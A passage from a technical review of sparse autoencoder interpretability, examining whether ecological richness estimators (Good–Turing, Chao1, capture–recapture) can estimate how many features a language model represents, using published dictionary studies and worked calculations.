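The study also can't show why rare concepts lack latents. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. The dictionary may have had too few examples to learn from, or Sonnet may never have developed a separate feature for the concept, in which case the dictionary isn't missing anything. The four categories also include only concepts with names that a researcher can search for. Nobody can count occurrences of deception or faulty code by searching for a name, so it is unclear whether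 the same threshold applies to them.

### Later tests

Later studies have mostly tested whether dictionaries represent common features first, without measuring the threshold again. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of K features from a fixed list, and that no feature always appears together with another. They then consider a dictionary that has K active latents at a time and reconstructs the activations almost as well as any dictionary of width M could. They prove that it must have a latent for every feature whose frequency is at least a certain constant times

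p(M + 1) + p(M + 2) + p(M + 3) + …,

the combined frequency of all features ranked below M. This guarantee is weak, because few single features are as common as all those together. If frequencies follow Zipf's law with s = 1.5, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide has only ten times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 90 million texts. They compared latents by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. About 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 at all five larger widths. More common latents were more likely to have such matches. We should expect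 this if wider dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones, although a persistent latent could also be the same mixture of features at every width.

They also found that a common concept can lose its latent and then regain it as the dictionary widens. At width 512, one latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At width 2,048, the closest equivalent fired on only 24% to 39% of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs, which now had latents of their own. At width 131,072, a general latent for "a" again fired on at least 93% of each group, alongside the specific latents. The drop at width 2,048 disappeared when the narrower dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the widest. Whether a concept has a latent therefore depends on how many latents can be active at once, as well as on the concept's frequency and the dictionary's width.

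Artificial data allow a more direct check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that a dictionary of 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 features in *SynthSAEBench*. But *SynthSAEBench* warns that a dictionary with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing several features in one latent. The benchmark scores latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent fires exactly when its feature is present. The best dictionaries averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the right answers for the 4,096 most common features. A feature can therefore be common enough to get a latent, but the latent may still miss it or fire when it is absent.

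### Training as a way of allocating latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath offer a simple model of why frequency matters in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat the latents as a budget that training divides among the features. Each latent serves only one feature, and the features lie at right angles to one another, so the losses from different features simply add up. If feature i has frequency p_i and receives n_i latents, the average loss is the sum, over all features, of

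p_i × L_i(n_i),

where L_i(n_i) is the loss when that feature is active. The best dictionary is the one that divides its M latents so as to make this sum as small as possible.

If each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, a feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is active. One latent reconstructs it perfectly, leaving only the penalty for activating a latent, λ, so a second latent would not help. Giving feature i its first latent therefore saves p_i × (1 − λ), and the best dictionary with M latents has one for each of the M most common features. In this case, the dictionary's width equals the number of features it has found.

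Some features have several dimensions. For instance, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these features *manifolds*. When they trained dictionaries on points from a circle, each latent fired on one arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, and this continued for dozens of latents. A dictionary might therefore lower its loss more by dividing a common manifold more finely than by representing a rare feature for the first time.

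To find out how much this matters, they assume that the loss for every feature falls as n^(−g), where a small g means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. In the best dictionary, moving a latent from one feature to another would not reduce the total loss. This makes n_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+g)). If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent s, there are two cases:

- If s is less than 1 + g, the number of features found grows in proportion to width.
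- If s is greater than 1 + g, it grows only as M^((1+g)/s). With s = 1.5 and g = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause the slower growth. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, all others needed just one latent, and s was 1.5. When g was small, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. A g of about 0.05 would produce this result, because the 97-millionth latent on the manifold would then reduce the loss by about as much as a first latent for the 3-millionth feature.

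We can't tell from the inclusion threshold which case is real. In the slow case, the model implies that the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as M^(−(1+g)), which for small g is close to 1/M whatever s is. So the pattern in Sonnet's dictionaries fits both a case where each latent represents a new feature and s is about 1, and a case where most latents represent parts of common manifolds and s is larger.

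Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real manifolds. The shape makes a large difference. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a g of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Earlier work had found this kind of variation in a real network, where a feature can be strongly or weakly present. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause a problem in practice.

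They also looked for direct signs of crowding, since many latents sharing a manifold with few dimensions should have very similar directions. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had a neighbour with such a similar direction. Many more did in a dictionary for an image-recognition network, but these could be duplicates.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Comparing two dictionaries of different widths can also show what the extra latents do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They called a latent in the wider dictionary *novel* if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower one was below 0.7. They called the rest *reconstruction latents*, because these mostly represent information the narrower dictionary already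 has. For example, a latent for "make sure" was novel because its closest counterpart had a similarity of about 0.35.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the work, tested this division by adding each latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one:

| Type of latent | Number | Share of the wider dictionary | Reduced the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
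| Novel | 657 | 43% | 628 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 57% | 281 |

Their summary gives the shares as about 35% and 65%, but the counts for this pair give 43% and 57%. Nearly all the novel latents reduced the error, so they seem to add information. Most reconstruction latents increased it, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

Bussmann and Leask concede that the cut-off of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary. For Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 better separated helpful additions from harmful ones. The shares would therefore differ for another network or cut-off. Two dictionaries of the same width shared only 94% of their latents at the 0.7 cut-off, so a few latents would count as "novel" even without any increase in width.

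Some reconstruction latents combine several older latents instead of refining a single one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary could use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one could use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The penalty on active latents favours the wider dictionary, even though it represents no new colours or shapes.

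To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a wide dictionary, describing each as a mixture of about four out of 2,304 more basic directions. The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. A language model given only descriptions of the basic directions picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the mixtures explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the latents are not just combinations of these 2,304 parts.

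Peng and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their embedding models. They think such combinations are typical of dictionaries that are too narrow or have too few active latents, and break up into basic features as the width and the number of active latents grow. The median cosine similarity among their latents for the first letters of words fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072, which suggests the latents had less in common.

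The two studies may disagree because only one of them increased the number of active latents along with dictionary width. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 42 to 44 active latents on an average token at every width from 3,072 to 98,304. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 in their narrowest dictionaries to 128 in their widest. They also predict that Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had too few active latents. If they are right, some of the latents counted as matches for a city or an animal combined that concept with a broader one.

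### Width as a measure of features found

The width of a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many features it has found, because the width includes dead latents and latents that are finer versions or combinations of those in narrower dictionaries. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's report noted that a dictionary of any size splits some features too finely and misses others that are too rare.

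Counting only distinct directions removes some of the duplication. Bussmann and Leask built a list by going through their GPT-2 dictionaries from narrowest to widest, adding only latents whose similarity to everything already listed was below 0.7. The first two dictionaries gave 1,425 distinct latents. The first seven, up to width 49,152, contained 97,536 latents in total but only about 40,000 distinct ones. From the first two dictionaries to the first seven, the number of distinct latents grew almost as fast as the maximum width (28-fold versus 32-fold).

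The number of features found may not have increased as fast. An equal mixture of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the cut-off. For a mixture of three, the similarity is only 0.58, so it would count as new even if all three parts were already on the list. Latents spread widely over a manifold would also count as separate.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives another reason not to judge what a dictionary is missing by its reconstruction error. Some of that error may have little to do with missing latents. Wide dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as narrow ones. The paper split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation vector could predict and a part that it could not. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same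 size as width grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. A dictionary trained on this part alone had less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable part, so the unpredictable part probably contains fewer undiscovered features.

A dictionary can have the right width and a reasonably low error but still miss almost all of the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Three common dictionary designs, each with 3,200 latents, accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The test was hard because so many features had to share so few dimensions, but a fourth design recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test.

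The number of alive latents is more useful for interpreting a missing latent. Sonnet's widest dictionary probably has no latent for a place whose name comes up once in 100 million tokens, whether or not Sonnet has a feature for it. If the dictionary has no latent for a place whose name comes up once in a million tokens, that is some evidence that Sonnet does not represent the place separately. The evidence is weaker if the place is part of a group, because more specific latents may fire instead, as happened with the letter "a".

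## What the estimators return on a trained dictionary

Good–Turing and Chao1 estimate what is unseen from the number of kinds seen only once or twice. This works for butterflies because traps occasionally catch rare species. But a dictionary leaves out nearly every feature below its inclusion threshold, and a feature without a latent is never counted, however much text a researcher runs. In a long sample, every working latent fires many times, so the estimated number of missing features is about zero, even if most of the network's features have no latent.

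No published study seems to have tried these estimators on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so the results here are calculations from published figures and simplifying assumptions, not tests on a real dictionary.

### A billion tokens of text

In Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million latents were alive, and a concept that came up roughly once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having its own latent. Over a billion tokens, a latent for such a concept should fire about 83 times. If tokens are independent, the chance that it fires exactly once is 83 × e^(−83), which is less than 1 in 10³⁴.

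If no latent is rarer than that, f1 and f2 are both zero, so Good–Turing predicts no new latents and Chao1 adds nothing to the 12 million already seen. But this dictionary has no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs, even though Sonnet can name them all.

A hypothetical network with a billion features shows how much a dictionary could miss. Its r-th most common feature is active on one token in r, and the dictionary has one latent for each of the 12 million most common features, which puts the threshold at 1 in 12 million. The frequencies of the other 988 million features, which have no latent, add up to about ln(1,000/12), or 4.4. An average token therefore has more than four active features that the dictionary lacks, but Good–Turing, applied to the latents, gives an estimate of zero.

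The formulas would work well on this network if the researcher could observe its features directly. In a billion tokens, the researcher would see about 852 million features, and Chao1 would estimate the total at 982 million. But the dictionary removes the rare features on which that estimate depends.

Real thresholds are not this sharp, and some concepts well below them do have latents. If one in a thousand of the rarer features had a latent, the dictionary would have 988,000 more latents, of which about 219,000 would fire once and 184,000 twice. Chao1 would rise from 12.0 million to 13.0 million, which is again the number of latents in the dictionary. Leaving out 999 of every 1,000 rare features divides f1, f2 and the estimated number of unseen features by a thousand.

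Some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues classed as dead could also be singletons in a larger sample. They used 10 million tokens, and a latent at the threshold has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample that size. In a billion tokens, some of the roughly 22 million latents that never fired would probably fire, a few of them only once. But these latents are also in the dictionary, so the total still could not exceed its width of 33.6 million.

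### Smaller samples

Singletons return if the researcher runs less text. These are the expected results for the imaginary network:

| Tokens | Latents seen | Seen once | New latents on the next token (Good–Turing) | Chao1 total | Chao1 total if every feature had a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.52 million | 0.42 million | 4.2 | 2.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 1 million | 2.9 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 | 7.3 million | 47 million |
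| 10 million | 9.7 million | 2.9 million | 0.29 | 11.7 million | 215 million |
| 100 million | 12.0 million | 2,600 | 0.00003 | 12.0 million | 645 million |
| 1 billion | 12.0 million | 0 | 0 | 12.0 million | 982 million |

With 100,000 tokens, four-fifths of the latents seen have fired only once, much like species counts from a barely explored forest. These singletons are latents in this dictionary that happen to be rare in a short text. They are evidence of how many other latents in the same dictionary have yet to fire, so Chao1 approaches 12 million as the sample grows and never exceeds it.

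When computed on latents, the estimate levels off at the number of latents that can fire, whether the network has 12 million features or a billion. Checking whether it levels off would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Similar uses and a similar mistake

The closest published work applies these estimators to the outputs of language models. Li and colleagues applied them to the theorems and diseases that models name. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question can have. Researchers usually sample few answers, so they miss some meanings. If a question has five possible meanings and their frequencies follow Zipf's law with s = 1, ten answers should miss about one of them.

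One of the estimators it starts from divides the number of meanings seen by 1 − f1/n, the Good–Turing estimate of their total probability. This treats their total probability as the share of all meanings that have been seen, which is right only if all meanings are equally common.

*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of how much new knowledge AI systems can discover, notes that f1/n estimates the chance that one more sample *from the current generator* will differ from everything in the batch. Outputs that this generator cannot produce do not affect the estimate. Some of the new outputs may also be invalid, so f1/n is only an upper limit on the chance of a valid discovery. Both problems apply to a dictionary, where the generator is the stream of text together with one fixed encoder, and the invalid outputs are stray firings.

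Microbiologists have run into the truncation problem. Programs such as DADA2 delete singletons from DNA data because they may be misreadings. *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used* (Deng, Umbach and Neufeld, 2024) says that many papers each year still compute Chao1 from the cleaned data, and that the results are meaningless.

Kleine Bardenhorst, Vital and colleagues (2022), in *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines*, measured the effect on three sets of human samples. They ran DADA2 on each sample separately, which is the default, and then on all samples together. In the pooled version, a sequence that appears once in one person's sample can survive if it also appears in someone else's. These are averages per sample:

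| Samples | Variants found separately | Singletons | Variants found when pooled | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliva | 373 | 11 | 3,178 | 2,045 |
| Gut, healthy people and Parkinson's patients | 256 | 1 | 820 | 251 |
| Gut, no diagnosis recorded | 227 | 0 | 593 | 129 |

When the samples were processed separately, the Chao1 estimate was almost identical to the number of variants observed, and Good–Turing coverage was almost 100%. The curves of variants against sample size flattened early, as they would if the samples were nearly complete. When the samples were pooled, none of the curves came close to flattening.

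Kleine Bardenhorst and colleagues also drew smaller random subsets from the cleaned data. In the last group of gut samples, this left an average of 216 variants, 12 of them singletons. These new singletons are evidence only of the 227 variants on the cleaned list, not of the 593 that pooling found. Deng and colleagues make the same objection, that subsampling creates singletons without restoring what the program removed.

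A short text sample has the same effect on a dictionary. Pooling resembles training a wider dictionary, because both lower the frequency below which items are lost. The comparison is imperfect because some of the variants that pooling keeps may be misreadings.

### A benchmark with a known answer

For a real network, nobody can compare an estimate with the true number of features. *SynthSAEBench*, which David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built to compare dictionary designs, makes this possible because its artificial 768-dimensional activations mix 16,384 known features. The features' base frequencies fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 along a Zipf curve with an exponent of 0.5.

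About two-thirds of the features form 128 family trees. A child feature such as "poodle" can be active only when its parent "dog" is active, and never together with a sibling such as "golden retriever". On average, 34 features are active at once.

The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the benchmark's 16,384 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than the model has features. They do not know the true number of features for any language model, and the geometry of the activations is little help in estimating it. By their calculation, ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than the benchmark's features do in 768.

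They match each latent to the feature whose direction is most similar. *Uniqueness* is the number of different features matched, divided by the number of latents. *SynthSAEBench*'s website gives these results for dictionaries with 25 active latents, and multiplying uniqueness by 4,096 gives the number of features matched:

| Design | Uniqueness | Features matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (latents in nested groups, each trained to reconstruct the input alone) | 0.999 | 4,091 | 0.88 |
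| JumpReLU | 0.989 | 4,049 | 0.73 |
| K largest, averaged over a batch | 0.984 | 4,029 | 0.73 |
| Original design | 0.898 | 3,677 | 0.56 |
| Matching pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.828 | 3,392 | 0.45 |

With 20 active latents, uniqueness ranged from 0.755 for matching pursuit to 0.987 for Matryoshka. Uniqueness counts every match, however poor, so 4,096 latents pointing in random directions would still match about 3,620 different features and score 0.88. The two lowest scores in the table are therefore not evidence that those dictionaries found thousands of features. F1, which depends on when the latents fire, is a better guide.

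We can work out roughly what Chao1 would return on this benchmark. Assume that the base frequencies are spread linearly between their two limits and that features are active independently of one another. Assume also that an ideal dictionary has one perfect latent for each of the 4,096 most common features. With 1,000 samples, the expected results are:

| Counted | True number | Seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chao1 total |
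|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 12,900 | 3,750 | 2,700 | 15,500 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 4,070 | 100 | 230 | 4,095 |

If someone counted the features directly, Chao1 would underestimate their number by about 5%. Applied to the latents, it would give the width of the dictionary, which is 75% below the number of features. The assumed frequencies add up to 59 active features rather than 34, so the real features must be rarer than assumed, and a sample of 1,000 would show fewer of them. This would change the size of the error but not its cause.

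Running more samples would make the dictionary look complete. In 100,000 samples, even a feature at the minimum base frequency would be active about 50 times, so Good–Turing would predict practically no new latents. But according to *SynthSAEBench*, the 4,096 most common features account for only about 25 of the 34 features active on an average sample. The other nine or so would have no latent in the dictionary.

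The benchmark also gives a reason to distrust singletons that remain in a very long sample. Some dictionaries, especially those with only 15 active latents, had latents that seemed dead but fired very occasionally. The benchmark's features are all far too common to explain such rare firing, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled on a poor solution. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens of real text could likewise be badly trained rather than detecting something rare.

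This test is far too easy in one respect, because the benchmark has no features as rare as those a language model might use once in a billion tokens. Anyone who could see the benchmark's features could find the total by counting them. The test therefore isolates the error that comes from the dictionary. In a real network, the heavy tail of rare features adds more error.

### Fitting a curve above the threshold

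One possible fix is to estimate how many features the dictionary left out at each frequency and correct for them. Ecologists do something similar when they fit a curve to species counts, because they can calculate how likely a sample is to miss a species of a given frequency.

For a dictionary, the fit also needs the probability that a feature of frequency p has a latent, which Templeton and colleagues' S-shaped curve estimates. If a tenth of the concepts at some frequency have a latent, each latent at that frequency stands for ten features. Adding up the number of features each latent stands for would give the total down to the frequency at which latents become too scarce to be informative.

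This requires each latent to match one feature and the curve to apply to every kind of feature. Templeton and colleagues measured the curve only on four categories of things with one-word names.

Below the range where latents are informative, the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the feature at rank 12 million is active on one token in 12 million, and the frequencies continue along a Zipf line from there. The number of features active at least once in a billion tokens is then 12 million × (83.3)^(1/s), which gives these totals for slopes that researchers have measured on latents:

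| s | Features active at least once per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | 28 billion |
| 0.74 | 4.7 billion |
| 1.00 | 1.0 billion |
| 1.20 | 0.48 billion |

For this repair, the researcher must assume both the slope of the curve below the threshold and the minimum frequency at which the curve ends. With s = 1, lowering that minimum from one in a billion to one in a trillion raises the estimated total from a billion features to a trillion.

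### Comparing dictionaries of growing width

A researcher could instead plot the number of distinct latents against dictionary width and look for a plateau, as ecologists do when they plot species against sample size. Haegeman and colleagues show that different parts of such a curve determine different measures of diversity. Simpson diversity, which mostly reflects common species, depends on the slope at the start. The number of species is the height the curve would reach with an infinite sample, so it depends on the part furthest from the data.

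The published data for dictionaries show no plateau. In Bussmann and Leask's GPT-2 dictionaries, the number of distinct latents grew almost as fast as the maximum width, in proportion to width^0.96. Extending the trend to a width of one billion would give about 560 million distinct latents, over four times the number of weights in GPT-2 small. These latents are unlikely to all be separate features.

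The comparison with sampling is also weak. Enlarging a sample of butterflies adds random catches to the smaller sample, and a common species can be missed for a while by chance. A wider dictionary comes from a new training run, which mostly adds features in order of frequency. Nothing in it corresponds to a singleton, so the formulas based on f1 and f2 lack the counts they need.

Some of the growth comes from sources other than new features. Wider dictionaries split old features into finer ones, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes conditions under which most new latents would do only that. Retraining with a different random seed also changes which latents the dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000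 latents for Llama 3 8B.

Peng and colleagues' theory suggests a stricter count, limited to latents that reappear in every wider dictionary. They predict that this set grows with width but leave the total number of features unknown. The requirement would exclude many latents that are accidents of a single training run, but nobody can apply it to the widest dictionary, which has no wider one to compare with and contains the rarest features found so far. Even if the count stopped growing with width, features could remain unfound because the text contained too few examples of them or because the extra latents died.

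To estimate the total number of features from this curve, a researcher must assume that each new distinct latent is a new feature and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the widest dictionary.

Changing the training text may help more than adding latents. Peng and colleagues' theorem covers dictionaries trained on unusual selections of text, which should still recover features common in that selection. If a chemical comes up once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 100,000 tokens of chemistry papers, a modest dictionary trained on those papers should be able to learn a latent for it, provided the network has a feature for it. This could show how much a general dictionary misses in one subject, but it would not give N.

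### Checking concepts from an outside list

The remaining repair uses evidence from outside the dictionary. The researcher lists concepts without looking at the latents, finds the share c that have one, and estimates

N ≈ number of features found / c.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked. The method works if marked and unmarked fish are equally likely to be in the later catch. For a dictionary, the corresponding assumption is that features with and without a latent are equally likely to be on the list.

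That assumption is badly wrong for any list a person would naturally write. With 12 million features found and latents for 60% of London's boroughs, the formula gives a total of 20 million features. A list of very common chemical elements, nearly all of which have latents, would give about 12 million. If 1% of a list of minor London streets had latents, the estimate would be 1.2 billion.

Even in *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is known, the estimate depends heavily on how we choose the features to check. Suppose again that a dictionary has found exactly the 4,096 most common features. If we choose features at random from the full list, a quarter of them have a latent, and the formula correctly gives 16,384. If we choose from the features active on random samples, about 25 in 34 have a latent, and the formula gives only about 5,600. Lists that people write are probably more like the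 second kind, because common concepts come to mind more easily.

Nobody has a random list of a language model's features, so this method cannot give N either. It can estimate how much of a chosen subject the dictionary covers, without any assumption about the shape of the tail. A researcher could collect concepts in that subject, group them by how often they occur in text, and report the share of each group that has a latent. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen concepts in a group had one, the share for the whole group would be between about 50% and 70%. The result would depend on how strictly the researcher judges a match, and a missing latent counts as a gap in the dictionary only if the network represents the concept.

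## Separately trained dictionaries as repeated samples

Running a dictionary on more text cannot reveal a feature that has no latent, but training another dictionary might. Two dictionaries trained with different seeds share only some of their latents. When two surveys of the same forest find partly different species, ecologists use the overlap to estimate how many species both surveys missed. The same calculation is easy to do for dictionaries, but the estimate has two large errors in opposite directions.

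### Estimating a total from an overlap

The method that biologists use with marked fish also works with lists of species. Suppose two birdwatchers survey a valley separately. The first lists 60 species, the second lists 50, and 30 species are on both lists. The first birdwatcher therefore found 60% of the second one's species. If she also found 60% of all the species in the valley, there are 100. In general, if two surveys find n₁ and n₂ kinds with m in common, the estimated total is

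N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

This is the *Lincoln–Petersen* estimator, the simplest form of *capture–recapture*. It assumes that the surveys are independent and that every kind is equally likely to appear in them.

For dictionaries, each training run counts as a survey, and each latent with a counterpart in the other dictionary counts as a recapture. If both dictionaries have M latents, the formula reduces to M divided by the share of latents that match.

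### When two latents count as the same

A latent is identified only by its position in a dictionary, and that position is arbitrary, so researchers have to decide which latents in separately trained dictionaries correspond. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose pair each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

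Chance matches are unlikely at this threshold. If a network's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others has a similarity of only about 0.15. Latents that are related but not identical are harder to classify. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, so a cut-off between them is reasonable. But Leask and colleagues preferred 0.4 over 0.7 for another network when they compared dictionaries of different widths.

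The estimated total depends on the matching rule. If a looser rule raised the share of matches from 42% to 60%, the estimate for a dictionary of 32,768 latents would fall from 78,000 to 55,000. Biologists who identify animals by DNA from hair samples have a similar problem. Gosky explains in *Bayesian Analysis and Matching Errors in Closed Population Capture Recapture Models* that close relatives can have indistinguishable profiles, so biologists count two animals as one and underestimate the population. With too strict a rule, they count one animal as two and overestimate it.

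### Two estimates and why they fail

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only the seed differed. They did the same with wider dictionaries for Llama 3 8B. They did not estimate a total, but the formula gives one for each network:

| Network | Latents per dictionary | Shared | Lincoln–Petersen total |
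|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 |

The usual standard error for the first total is small, at under 400, but it accounts only for chance. Further results from the same paper contradict the total.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, making nine in total. About 35% of latents, or around 11,500 per dictionary, had no match in any of the other eight. Across all nine dictionaries, about 103,000 latents appear only once, which is already more than the estimated total of 78,000. If every latent had a 42% chance of recurring in any other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be absent from all eight others, which is about 420 latents per dictionary.

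Comparing dictionaries of different widths provides another test. If dictionaries were random samples from a fixed pool of 78,000 kinds, two with 16,384 latents each should share 21% of them, and two with 65,536 each should share 84%. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction falls as width increases, so the extra latents in a wider dictionary must be much less repeatable than the rest.

The estimate also depends on how long the dictionaries were trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched after 5 million vectors and 29% after 50 million. The formula would put the total number of features at 50 times the dictionary's width in the first case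 and 3.4 times in the second, although the network is the same.

A researcher would not notice this from reconstruction quality, because Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well with 50 million vectors as with 500 million. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same problem with small training budgets, and recommends comparing every similarity score with the score for random dictionaries. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent, so the 36 pairs formed by nine dictionaries do not count as 36 independent measurements.

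### Unequal chances of recurring

The equal-chances assumption matters because its failure pushes the estimate down. Let q be the probability that a given kind of latent appears in any one run. On average a dictionary then contains Σq kinds and shares Σq² of them with another, so the formula returns about

(Σq)² / Σq².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this expression cannot exceed the number of kinds with a nonzero chance of appearing. Suppose 10,000 kinds each have a 90% chance of appearing and 90,000 each have a 10% chance. Each dictionary then contains about 18,000 kinds and two dictionaries share about 9,000, so the expression gives 18,000²/9,000 = 36,000 instead of 100,000. It is the Simpson diversity of the q values, so it mostly counts the kinds that nearly every run finds.

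Rare latents do tend to be less repeatable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, paired the latents of two dictionaries for Pythia 160M and grouped the pairs by firing frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
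| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose about repeatability, because they brought the average similarity to about 0.80 by choosing the design and training settings carefully. About 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Counting those as matches gives a Lincoln–Petersen total of about 19,700, a quarter of the total from Paulo and Belrose's figures for the same network. The true totals could differ because the two studies used activations from different places in the network. But Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide, a looser matching rule and settings chosen for consistency, any of which would lower the estimate.

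Firing frequency only partly explains which latents recur across runs. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the most frequent latents recurred in every run and the least frequent in none. Between these extremes, however, many unmatched latents fired more often than matched ones.

The most detailed measurements of q come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

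About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 91 of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most four. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable. If every latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in each of the other dictionaries, nearly all would reappear in 58 to 84 of them.

With an average overlap of 75%, the Lincoln–Petersen total is about 21,800, which is implausibly low given the unstable latents alone. Each dictionary has about 1,600 of them, so all 96 have about 154,000. If matching sorted latents neatly into kinds, each unstable kind would appear in at most five dictionaries, so there would be at least 31,000 unstable kinds.

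The unstable share varies a lot between settings. In one layer of Pythia 160M it rose from 6% to 47% as the width increased from 16,384 to 65,536, but in an earlier layer of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9%. In the three layers of Gemma 2 2B tested, it never exceeded about 4%.

### What every run misses

The worst case of unequal chances is a feature that almost no run finds. These dictionaries all have a similar inclusion threshold, so a concept far below it is likely to be missing from every one. If a concept has a 1% chance of getting a latent in each run, the chance of finding it in nine runs is only 9%. In both seed studies, the runs also saw the same data in the same order, so a concept that never appeared in that text could not get a latent in any run.

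Suppose training always found the M most common features. Two dictionaries would then match completely, and the formula would return M however many features the network had. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts something close to this.

Complete agreement between seeds would therefore not be evidence that a dictionary is complete. Researchers can also increase agreement without finding more features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of designs, the original design had 0.3% unstable latents when about 62 were active per token, compared with 9.8% for the K-largest design with 64 active. But the original design reconstructed the activations less well, accounting for 83% of the variance instead of 89%. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* changes the K-largest design and improves both stability and reconstruction. Any such increase in stability lowers the Lincoln–Petersen total, although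 the network has as many features as before.

### Different divisions of the same region

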